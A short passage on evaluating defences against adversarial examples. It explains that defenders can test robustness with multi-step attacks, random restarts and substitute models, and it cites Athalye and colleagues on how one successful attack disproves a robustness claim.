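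Because defenders own the target, they can avoid this mistake more easily than attackers can exploit it. They can attack the target directly with many steps and random starting points, then repeat the test with several substitutes, including some that use the same defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that defenders still have to show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness.
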